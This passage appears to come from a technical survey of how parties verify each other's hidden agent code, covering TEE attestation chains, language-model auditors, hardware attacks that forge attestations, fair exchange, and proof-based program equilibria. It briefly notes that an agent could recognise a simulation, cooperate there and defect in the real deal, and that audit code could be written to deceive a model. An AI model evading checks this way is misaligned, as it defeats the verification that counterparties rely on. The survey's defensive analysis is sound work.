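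bryjnar objected to the sealed environment itself. For an owner to believe a report, the environment has to sign it, presumably with the owner's private key. The environment then has both parties' keys and can sign whatever it likes. Under FHE, by contrast, B uses its signing key on A's encrypted data without showing the key to anyone.

The objection fits a design that Chaki, Schallhart and Veith first published in 2007. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki, 2016) calls the server at its centre the "amanat", an old legal term for a noble prisoner confined to a contract partner's site. The server belongs to the customer (B) and holds B's private signing key, but it stands on the premises of the supplier (A). A gives it the source code. The server compiles the code, runs the verification tools, and writes a detailed report for A and a brief one for B. It then signs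 the executable together with B's report.

All messages from the server pass through A's filter, so A can read them and block any that reveal too much. A can't forge a message, because the signing key is inside the server. The server could still hide pieces of source code in the random numbers of its signatures, which was also a risk in the signed-verdict protocol. To prevent this, the server generates its random numbers during set-up and encrypts each one separately. For each certificate, A receives the key that decrypts the matching number and can check that the server used that number.

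Chaki and his colleagues proved two theorems about the protocol under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that if the protocol finishes successfully, the executable and B's report come from the same source code, except in a negligible fraction of runs. The second is that B learns nothing about the source code beyond what the executable and the report contain.

Neither theorem helps if somebody opens the server and copies the key. Chaki considers putting the server with a third party, but A's code would then leave A's premises. The alternative is to keep the server at A's site under a physical seal, with alarms and regular inspections. This assumes that A has no rational incentive to break the seal, which is true only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the value of a forged certificate.

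*Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021) replaces the seal with a TEE and removes B's key altogether. The checking program makes its own key, as in step 3 above, and B verifies the result through three certificates:

| Certificate | Signed with | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chip maker's key | The chip's public key |
| Computation | The chip's key | The program's measurement and its public key |
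| Compliance | The program's key | A hash of A's executable and the results of the checks |

B starts with the maker's well-known public key and uses each certificate to get the key that verifies the next. Neither A's nor B's private key enters the TEE. If the program misused its own key, it could issue false verdicts but could not sign anything in B's name. If a task did require B's key, B could see from the attestation which program would receive it. bryjnar's objection therefore applies to a sealed environment whose contents the parties can't identify, but not to an attested one.

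Even with attestation, B must trust that the program is harmless, because a measurement only identifies the program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) uses TEEs to protect traffic between users and language models. In its design, each client reads the source code, rebuilds it, and accepts the measurement only if it matches both the rebuilt version and an entry in a public log. The log ensures that everyone sees the same release. But the paper acknowledges that reviewing code does not prove it harmless, so a malicious programmer might still hide something that reviewers miss. Ease of review is a reason to keep the checking program short.

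The parties also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. The attacker might not be able to read a TEE that was already running, but A would expose its code by sending it to the fake one.

### Running the analysis on B's machine

In *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis*, A sells a program to B, and B hosts the TEE. The checking program compiles A's source code and compares the result with the executable A supplied. It also tests whether the source has the agreed properties. B can safely use the executable if both checks succeed.

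As host, B can also start every run, which prevents A from repeating an analysis until it passes and hiding the failures. Some analyses search only a random part of the program's possible states and can miss a fault. If an analysis finds a particular fault 90% of the time, A could expect a clean result after about ten attempts. B may also have to settle for a pass or fail result, because an example of how the program goes wrong could reveal how it works.

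The researchers built a system for WebAssembly, a compact program format that many web browsers run, and tested it on 33 files. On average, the analysis took 139.3% longer inside an AMD TEE than outside one, with a range of 7.7% to 367.5%, and used 54.8% more memory. However, the machine without a TEE had an Intel processor, so the different processors may account for some of the difference. The tests explored the programs' behaviour without looking for any particular fault.

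### Tying the verdict to the agent that is running

An agent's owner usually keeps the executable private too, so B can't compile the source, compare the result with the executable, and run it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a chain of certificates for this case. Two public programs, a builder and an auditor, run in TEEs. The builder compiles A's source code and certifies which source produced which executable. The auditor runs the agreed tests on the source and certifies the verdict. Each certificate contains hashes instead of the code. When B later deals with A's agent, the agent's own machine attests which executable it is running.

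With short made-up hashes, B might see this:

| Evidence | Hash of source | Hash of executable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's certificate | 41 | 93 | |
| Auditor's certificate | 41 | | Pass |
| Attestation from the running agent | | 93 | |

The agent runs executable 93, and the builder compiled that executable from source 41, which passed the audit. If A had submitted a harmless program for the audit and built its agent from a different one, the first two rows would contain different source hashes. The certificates also include a hash of the build settings, which must match. A needs to run the audit only once per version, and B can then check any number of copies of the agent.

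As with a commitment, A should add a long random number to the program so that B can't find a secret threshold by trying every value. Putting the number in a comment wouldn't work, because compilers discard comments and the hash of the executable would stay the same.

Imamura notes several other limits. A can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so B should specify the required audit in advance. A library the agent loads while running may change without changing the executable, so the agent's machine has to attest such libraries separately. If a chip maker withdraws its approval of a vulnerable version of its TEE, certificates from that version stop being valid and A has to repeat the audit. The prototype covers only the auditor's part. It checks a Python script inside an Intel TEE using Bandit, a tool that searches for common security mistakes.

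### Language models as auditors

The auditor can also be a language model, because a TEE runs the model as ordinary software. Allen and colleagues describe a model that reads an agent's hidden code inside a TEE and gives it a reputation score based on known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and back doors. The TEE's attestation ties the score to the hash of the code, and B checks that the agent's own attestation contains the same hash. Allen and colleagues prefer this to zero-knowledge proofs because the qualities that make an agent trustworthy are hard to write as equations.

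*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) makes a similar proposal, in which the user and the attestation provider write down the user's concerns and a public model checks the private code against them. It calls the result a "soft guarantee" because the attestation shows what the model answered but not that the answer is right. Allen and colleagues leave open how well such audits would work on code written to deceive the model.

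An auditor that answers questions can also reveal too much. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model in a TEE uses software tools to explore a private code repository and answers a verifier's questions about it. The system keeps a log in which every entry includes a hash of the previous one, so no answer can be removed unnoticed. A verifier with unlimited questions could reconstruct the code, so the system also limits how many questions the verifier can ask and how much information the answers contain. These limits would have to be very tight to protect a single number such as A's payment threshold.

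### Physical attacks on server chips

Everything so far assumes that the chip's secrets do not leak. A server holds most of a TEE's data in memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts the data before writing it there. In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacks affect Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine.

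| Attack | Memory type | Products | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | The key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

WireTap only observes encrypted data as it travels to and from memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack's interposer is built from readily available second-hand electronics. With the stolen key, the researchers could produce SGX attestations that Intel's checking software accepted. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers demonstrated the attack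 against four blockchain networks. In one case, they joined a test network with a forged attestation and received its central secret.

Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of just observing it. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says that an attacker with brief access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could do this without leaving a trace.

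Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap approach to current servers in *TEE.fail*. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign attestations for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU workloads without protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, but someone who owns the machine can do that.

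*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can compare ciphertexts. Public-key encryption avoids this weakness by adding fresh randomness. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this flaw. Chuang and colleagues explain that switching to deterministic encryption allowed server chips to protect about a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

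The manufacturers do not dispute the results but say their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel said this about WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. It also said that an integrity setting on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel repeated its position in *TEE.fail* (2025) for three more generations of its server processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix for either type of attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the memory encryption on existing chips with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible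 for the foreseeable future.

AMD sometimes addresses physical attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates for one such attack on its security processor.

### Who should host the machine

The attacks matter most when the host has something to gain. If A hosts the TEE and breaks it, A can forge a passing result. If B hosts it, B can use the chip's stolen key to attest that the agreed checking program is running, while actually running one that copies A's code. Imamura therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud company with guarded data centres.

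An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. A could extract a key from a server in its own office and claim that the verdict came from the cloud. According to the post by Ritual's employee, Google's cloud did not sign any statement placing an Intel or AMD TEE in its data centres, so a copy of Google's published start-up software running in a basement would produce an identical-looking attestation. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign for the chips they control, but the tools were not yet available. B can also choose to accept only specific processors that it knows are in a secure place.

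A guarded building does not protect against attacks that need only software. Tom's Hardware describes one such attack on AMD's server processors, Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The researchers reported a success rate of 100%. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another, which extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Chip makers can often block software attacks with updates, but B has to check that the host has installed them.

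A host can also learn something about the code without breaking the encryption, for example by observing when the checking program reads memory or how long it runs. AMD's *SNPeek* classifies the side-channel techniques in one such toolkit as known and outside SEV-SNP's guarantees. A checking program can reduce the leak by doing the same amount of work whatever the code contains, though this makes it slower.

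The Ritual employee's post argues that a government could order a cloud company to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. The TEE is meant to keep the company from reading the data, but the company controls much of the software and equipment around it. If the government also obtained the chip's root keys from the manufacturer, which the post describes as speculative, the protection would fail completely.

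### How the four methods compare

The table assumes that A keeps its code secret wherever the method allows it.

| | FHE with a signed verdict | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-execution | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of A's code | B learns one bit per run | B learns the property and any published certificate | The re-executing party sees the code | The host sees only encrypted code, if the chip holds |
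| Secrecy of B's validator | Yes, with circuit privacy | No | The re-executing party sees it | Possible, but A can't see what B tests |
| Correctness of the verdict | B's own validator produces it, and A can't change it | A can't feasibly prove a false verdict | At least one honest party must repeat the check | Depends on the chip and the attested program |
| Binding to the running program | None | Yes, with a proof for every action | Yes, for outputs that someone repeats | Yes, if the agent itself runs under attestation |
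| Who must be trusted | A must trust B's choice of test | Nobody, or at least one participant in the setup | The re-executing party | The chip's maker, the host, and the reviewers of the program |
| What one failure exposes | Stealing a reused key reveals A's code | A missing equation or a leaked setup secret allows false proofs | A dishonest party can leak the code or approve a false output | A stolen attestation key allows forged verdicts and can expose code |
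| Cost | Minutes for a language model to read a dozen lines | Over 1,000 times the original computation for a small language model | One more run | A few per cent for language models, more for some program analysis |

The row on failures gives the strongest reason not to rely on a TEE alone. Someone who finds a mistake in a zero-knowledge validator can prove false claims but normally still can't read A's code. Someone who breaks a TEE can potentially do both, and may be able to use a key from one machine to deceive everyone who accepts any genuine chip of that type. However, a TEE can run nearly any existing analysis tool without major changes. Imamura argues that proof systems can't yet handle work as heavy as compiling software or having a language model audit it, because larger computations take more resources to prove.

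### Using hardware and cryptography together

A TEE can do the part of the work that is too slow for cryptography, while cryptography limits the damage if the chip fails.

B can evaluate FHE ciphertexts inside a TEE. The attestation then shows A that B ran the agreed computation, and it takes far less time than the proof systems that Viand and colleagues tested. If B breaks the chip, A's code is still encrypted, so B can't read it directly and can use only the attacks that the signed-verdict protocol already allowed.

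A second combination checks a formal proof inside the TEE. Party A uses a solver on its own computer to prove, for example, that its code never pays an account outside an approved list. Imamura's auditor can take this proof as a private input and check it, and B learns only that a valid proof exists. A proof checker can be much smaller than a solver or a language model, so A and B have less software to review. Someone who broke the chip's security could still forge the auditor's result.

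A could remove that risk from the verdict by proving the code's property once with a zero-knowledge proof. A TEE would then attest each action, which avoids a slow proof of execution. A would also have to prove that its commitment contains the program the chip measured, so that the proof and the attestation refer to the same program. If the chip failed, B would no longer know that A was running this program, but A's proof about the program would still hold.

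B could guard against forged attestations with the random checks described earlier, in which A must produce a full proof of execution for a small share of its actions or lose a deposit.

The parties can also use several TEEs with different hosts, which makes a forged verdict less likely. If each of three hosts independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest and able to break its chip, the chance that all three forge the same verdict is at most 0.0125%. But if every host receives A's whole code, the chance that at least one can read it rises to about 14%. A can avoid this by splitting the code into random-looking shares, one for each host, and having the TEEs run the validator through secure multi-party computation. An attacker would then have to break several chips to read the code, but the machines would have to exchange data throughout the check, which brings back much of the delay that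 the hardware was meant to avoid.

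## Verification in both directions

In most deals both parties have something to lose, so A and B each need evidence about the other's program. Each party therefore has both hidden code and a validator. They could run a one-way protocol twice, once in each direction, but one run has to finish first. If A gets its verdict about B first, A can stop before B learns anything about A.

A single joint computation on both programs has the same problem, because the results still travel in separate messages. The party that can read its result first can withhold the message that the other needs. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if either both parties receive their results or neither does.

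### Cleve's theorem

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot have this guarantee in general. His proof concerns coin tossing, in which A and B want a random bit that neither can influence. A simple protocol by Manuel Blum shows the difficulty:

1. A picks a random bit and sends B a commitment to it.
2. B picks a random bit and sends it to A.
3. A opens the commitment. The result is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

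A learns the result after step 2, while B has to wait for step 3. If A wants a 1 and sees a 0, it can refuse to open the commitment. If B then tosses a coin of its own, A gets a 1 from the original toss in 1/2 of runs and from B's coin in another 1/4, for a total of 3/4. Counting an unfinished toss as 0 would not help, because a party that wanted a 0 could force one by stopping.

More rounds can shrink this bias but never remove it. At every point in a protocol, each party has a bit it would use if the other went silent. Before the first message, the two parties' bits are independent and agree half the time. At the end they always agree. Agreement must therefore increase somewhere in between, and at that point one party's bit is more up to date than the other's. That party can bias the result by looking at its bit and deciding whether to stop. In a protocol with *r* rounds, one party can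 always achieve a bias of at least a constant divided by *r*. *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) notes that the theorem extends to larger groups in which at least half the members are dishonest.

A method that could fairly compute any function could also compute whether two random bits differ, which would produce an unbiased coin flip. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out such a method, but some functions can still be computed fairly. Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed in 2008 that two parties can fairly compute whether their private bits are both 1. A and B could use this to learn whether both are willing to deal, but the result does not automatically extend to a computation that also runs each party's validator on the other's code.

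### Limiting what a party gains by stopping

The parties can reduce the problem to an exchange of keys. Their joint computation encrypts each party's verdict with a random key and gives that key to the other party, so neither can read its verdict until the other sends the key. The computation also produces commitments that let each party check the key it receives.

In gradual release, the two parties take turns handing over their keys one bit at a time. A party that stops is at most one bit ahead, so it needs about half as many guesses as the other to find the rest of the key it is receiving. This is reasonably fair only if both have similar computers. Suppose A stops when it lacks 49 bits and B lacks 50. If A can try a trillion keys a second, it needs at most about nine minutes. If B can try a billion a second, it may need 13 days.

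With a deposit, stopping costs money:

1. A pays a deposit into a smart contract, which also stores commitments to both keys.
2. B publishes its key by a first deadline. If B doesn't, the contract refunds A.
3. A reads its verdict and publishes its own key by a second deadline. The contract then returns the deposit. If A misses the deadline, the contract pays the deposit to B.

Outsiders see the keys but not the encrypted verdicts, so they learn nothing about the verdicts. The deposit has to exceed whatever A could gain by keeping B from learning the verdict.

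A third party can also guarantee fairness without taking part in ordinary exchanges:

1. A encrypts its key with the third party's public key and sends B the ciphertext, with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains the right key.
2. B checks the proof and sends A its own key.
3. A sends B its key unencrypted.

If A skips the last step, B gives the third party the ciphertext and B's key. The third party decrypts the ciphertext, sends A's key to B, and sends B's key to A. Cleve's theorem does not rule this out, because if the third party is honest, only one of the three participants is cheating. But the third party has to be reachable, and it must not help either side cheat.

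### When the verdict only decides whether to deal

A and B don't need this machinery if the verdicts matter only for the deal itself. If A learns that B's code passed and then stops, B treats the silence as a fail and refuses to deal. A loses the deal and learns one bit about B's code, which the limit on runs already allows for.

Fairness matters when the bit is valuable in itself, for example because it shows whether B would give in to a certain threat. The parties can then use a deposit if they can put a price on the bit, or a third party if they can't. Gradual release makes sense only between parties who roughly know each other's computing power.

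Another problem arises when both programs have to act at the same moment, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each party's program cooperates once it has received a pass for the other program. A sends the last message, and its program cooperates. If B withholds that message from its own program, B's program has no pass for A's and defects, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. A proof of execution would not reveal this, because B's program ran correctly on the input it had. Requiring a receipt from B's program would not help either, because the receipt would then be the last message and could be withheld in the same way. The parties can solve this with a public record that contains both verdicts and a rule that a move counts only if it comes with a proof that the program read the record.

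### Programs that predict each other

Even when the exchange is perfectly fair, verification can be circular. If A's program cooperates only when B's program will, B's validator has to predict a program that is itself predicting B's. Comparing the programs' texts avoids this problem only if they are exact copies. If each program instead runs the other to see what it does, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end.

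*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the simulation with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though they seem to be stuck waiting for each other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the definition of FairBot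 alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. The FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines how this works for two such programs. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* has a proof, then both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Together with *S* itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
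2. The programs find that proof and cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what *S* asserts, so they amount to a proof of *S*.
4. *S* therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

No similar argument leads two FairBots to defect, because they don't act on proofs of defection. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which does. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science students and faculty what two FairBot-like programs would do, about 95% wrongly expected them to defect.

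### Limits on the search

FairBot as defined could search forever for a proof. Critch and colleagues study a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves the form of Löb's theorem that this limit requires. The limit can change the outcome. For example, a CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") that searches only proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because even the obvious proof of defection is longer than that.

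The time needed to try every string in order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But a program finishes almost at once if the first string it tries is the right proof, so the programs could run quickly if someone found the proof beforehand and supplied it. DUPOC also cannot reward a cooperative program whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Finding this proof takes a stronger proof system, which assumes that the ordinary one is free of contradictions. Without that assumption, the system cannot prove that another program's search for a proof will fail.

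### What the Lean formalisation proves

Duclaux and colleagues have checked much of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the results less valid, because Lean accepts only correct proofs. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and 45 outcomes. An automated pipeline proved 40 of those outcomes again by itself.

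The newer work fixes a specific proof system based on ordinary arithmetic. Some of its outcomes are:

| Programs | Outcome | Length limits covered |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate | All above some unknown threshold |
| DUPOC and a program that always defects | Both defect | All |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates | All |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on an open question | All above some unknown threshold |

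Critch and colleagues left the outcome of the match between DUPOC and CUPOD as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Both searches must therefore fail, and each program plays its default move.

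The formalisation also corrects an example in the earlier paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". This program defects against every program once its proof-search limit is large enough, although Critch and colleagues state that it cooperates with one that always cooperates. If it finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the sentence true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

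Two PrudentBots cooperate if they can use proofs of any length, but they may defect if proof length is limited. The outcome under a limit depends on how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be about as short as the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do rather than running them, because a full search is impractical. Their theorems give no usable length limit or running time for a real agent.

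### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld's 2018 proposal keeps two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If both players use it, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that cooperates outright, and every earlier copy does the same, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 calls on average.

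The price is that a program that always defects sometimes gets away with it. With the payoffs used so far, it earns 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. At ε = 0.05 this is 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. Always defecting doesn't pay as long as ε is below 1/2, but a program that defects only occasionally can do slightly better than one that always does. To make cooperation the best reply to Oesterheld's program, ε must be no more than 1/3. (Oesterheld's own limit is 2/3, because a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5 in his version of the game.)

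*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulating program and DUPOC also cooperate with each other if DUPOC has no limit on proof length. The simulating program cooperates if DUPOC does. DUPOC can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the simulating program cooperates, and it therefore cooperates too. A and B therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance.

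Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players, each program has two others to run, so calls multiply faster than they end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared source of random numbers, which makes all the copies at the same depth stop together. Time limits cause problems even with two players. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that can cooperate but defects if simulating its opponent takes more than a second. It may therefore defect against a slow partner that would have cooperated.

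### What these methods need when the code is hidden

DUPOC and Oesterheld's program both read the other side's code. A validator's verdict can replace that step only if the validator can run the committed program or reason about it.

Proof search is awkward when both programs are secret, because A knows its own code but not B's. A therefore cannot prove how its program will treat B's in particular. But A can prove how its program treats every program of a certain kind. Let *V* be a public validator that passes a program only if it follows this rule: cooperate on receiving a valid proof that the other side's committed program passes *V*, and otherwise defect. (*V* can refer to itself through a standard programming technique that gives a program access to its own text.) The exchange then goes as follows:

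1. A and B agree on *V*, and each publishes a commitment to its program.
2. Each proves in zero knowledge that its own program passes *V*, and adds the proof to the public record.
3. Each program reads the record, finds the other side's proof and cooperates.
4. Each party sends its move with a proof of execution.

Neither program has to predict the other or search for anything. The rule resembles a condition that Critch and colleagues describe, under which a program cooperates with every agent whose cooperation is easy to verify. But *V* rejects programs that would cooperate under a differently worded rule, and DUPOC might have accepted those programs.

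With simulation, the parties must run both secret programs in a joint computation, such as a garbled circuit. A circuit has a fixed size, so the chain of calls needs a maximum length. At ε = 0.05, a maximum of 100 calls leaves about a 0.6% chance that the chain is unfinished, and the programs need a default move for that case. The simulated program must also receive the same input as in the actual deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a program able to recognise a simulation could cooperate in it and then defect in the actual deal.

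With either method, both parties have to commit to their programs and validators before anyone evaluates a validator. Otherwise B could submit one program after another until one passed A's hidden test, or choose its question about A's code after seeing an earlier verdict. The commitments also have to be inputs to the programs, not part of their text. If A's program contained B's commitment and B's contained A's, each party would need the other's commitment before it could compute its own.

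Neither party needs to learn which program the other is running. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, each of which received only an uncertain signal about its opponent. When the programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, full cooperation appeared once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When they required certainty, the signal had to identify the opponent completely. A proof under *V* can provide certainty while revealing far less, because it establishes only the relevant fact and keeps the rest of the program secret.

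### Revealing secrets on condition that the other side does

Some deals fail because the parties lack information about each other's circumstances rather than about each other's code. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries on the verge of war, one country could prove its strength only by letting inspectors see its weak point too.

A numerical example shows the loss this causes. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong country then expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.2. If the first country thinks its opponent has a 20% chance of being strong, it does best to offer 0.2. A strong opponent refuses, and war gives the first country 0.1 on average and the second 0.7. Both would have preferred a split that gave the first country 0.2 and the second 0.8.

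In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player submits a device that determines what the player does and discloses, depending on the other player's device. The second country's device reveals everything if the first country's device is bound to offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and plays the strategy that most limits the first country's payoff.

They prove that such devices can sustain every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the minimum the others could hold it to. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Verified disclosure removes a restriction in earlier work by Françoise Forges, which allowed only conditional commitments and so covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its private information.

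The result assumes that each player can prove its private information, commit to both its action and its disclosure, and make both depend on the other's device. The players also need a shared random signal, but no other trusted third party. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities.

They also describe programs that achieve nearly the same result by simulating each other, with a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating outright. If the highest payoff in the game is 1 and ε = 0.01, no player can gain more than about 0.02 by switching programs.

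But a player who shows its whole program may reveal its private information straight away. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules, or comparing the programs inside a sealed environment or through secure multi-party computation. With the tools described earlier, A could publish its strategy, commit to its private data, and open the commitment only if B's program meets the condition.

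Fairness matters much more here than in an exchange of verdicts. In the model, the disclosures are simultaneous, but on a real network one arrives first, and a secret such as the location of a weak point keeps its value even if the deal then fails. If only one side has a secret, the other can make a binding commitment before learning it. If both have secrets, they need a third party to settle disputes, or a deposit worth more than the secret that arrives first.

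## What a passed check shows about trustworthiness

Even when the cryptography works perfectly, B learns only that A's running program passed the validator. How useful that is to B depends on what a validator can establish about a program and how closely the tested property matches what B cares about.

### No validator is right about every program

A behavioural property of a program depends on what the program does, such as never paying a stranger, rather than on how it is written, such as being under 1,000 lines long. Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no validator can give the right verdict on every program.

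A short program shows why. Suppose *V* is a validator that is meant to pass exactly those programs that never pay a stranger. A writes a program that does the following:

1. Run *V* on this program's own text.
2. If the verdict is pass, pay a stranger.
3. If the verdict is fail, pay nobody.

This program pays a stranger if *V* passes it and never pays anyone if *V* fails it, so either verdict is wrong. The only other possibility is that *V* runs forever without giving a verdict.

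The theorem assumes that programs have no limit on running time or memory. If a program has a fixed size and a time limit, a validator could in principle try every input. But if the program takes a single 64-bit number, trying every input at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

### Rejecting whatever comes without a proof

B only needs a validator that never passes a bad program, even if it fails some good ones. Such a validator can fail every program that comes without a valid proof of the property. A then has to find the proof, as in proof-carrying code.

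A validator that always gives a verdict and never passes a bad program must reject some good ones. If *V* is such a validator, it fails the program above, which then pays nobody, so *V* has rejected a program that never pays a stranger. A similar program can be written for any other validator of this kind.

Ordinary programs can have the same problem. A's program might choose whom to pay by a long calculation that always arrives at an approved account, although A can't prove that it does. A can often solve this by adding a check immediately before every payment that stops the program if the recipient isn't on the approved list. The proof is then short because it doesn't have to cover the earlier calculation.

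### Exact properties and trustworthiness

A proof needs a property that can be stated exactly. One example is "this agent never spends more than £500 a day", once the parties have agreed what counts as spending and when a day begins. Another is "this wrapper blocks every call that deletes a file", where a wrapper is a small program that all of the agent's commands must go through. A validator can establish either property by reading only the code that enforces it, provided the agent cannot bypass that code.

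Both properties leave gaps. An agent that keeps to its daily limit can still sign a contract committing its owner to pay £10,000 next year. An agent that can't delete a file may be able to overwrite it with blanks. B can close each gap with another property, but only after noticing the gap.

"Trustworthy" has no exact statement of this kind. B would call an agent trustworthy if B could rely on it for fair treatment in situations that neither party had foreseen, and a list of forbidden actions can't cover those. Gabbay gives a similar warning about his certificates for single actions. A valid certificate shows that the action meets the specification, but not that the specification was the right one.

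For a narrow deal, proof of one exact property may be all B needs. Suppose B is selling A a file, and a program holding A's money provably pays B when it receives a file with an agreed hash. B can send the file without knowing anything else about A. This protects A less well, because the hash shows that the file is the agreed one but not that its contents are accurate.

### Agents whose source is mostly weights

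When an agent is a short program built around a language model, its behaviour depends mainly on the model's billions of weights, and B learns little about them by reading the code.

Testing the model doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. The paper concludes that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with enough structure for one calculation to cover many inputs.

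Neural-network verification does this for ranges of numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the second layer adds the results. The simplest method computes the range of each value separately. Both first-layer results lie between −2 and 2, so the method gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. But the sum is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If B wants proof that the output never exceeds 3, this method can't provide it, even though it is true.

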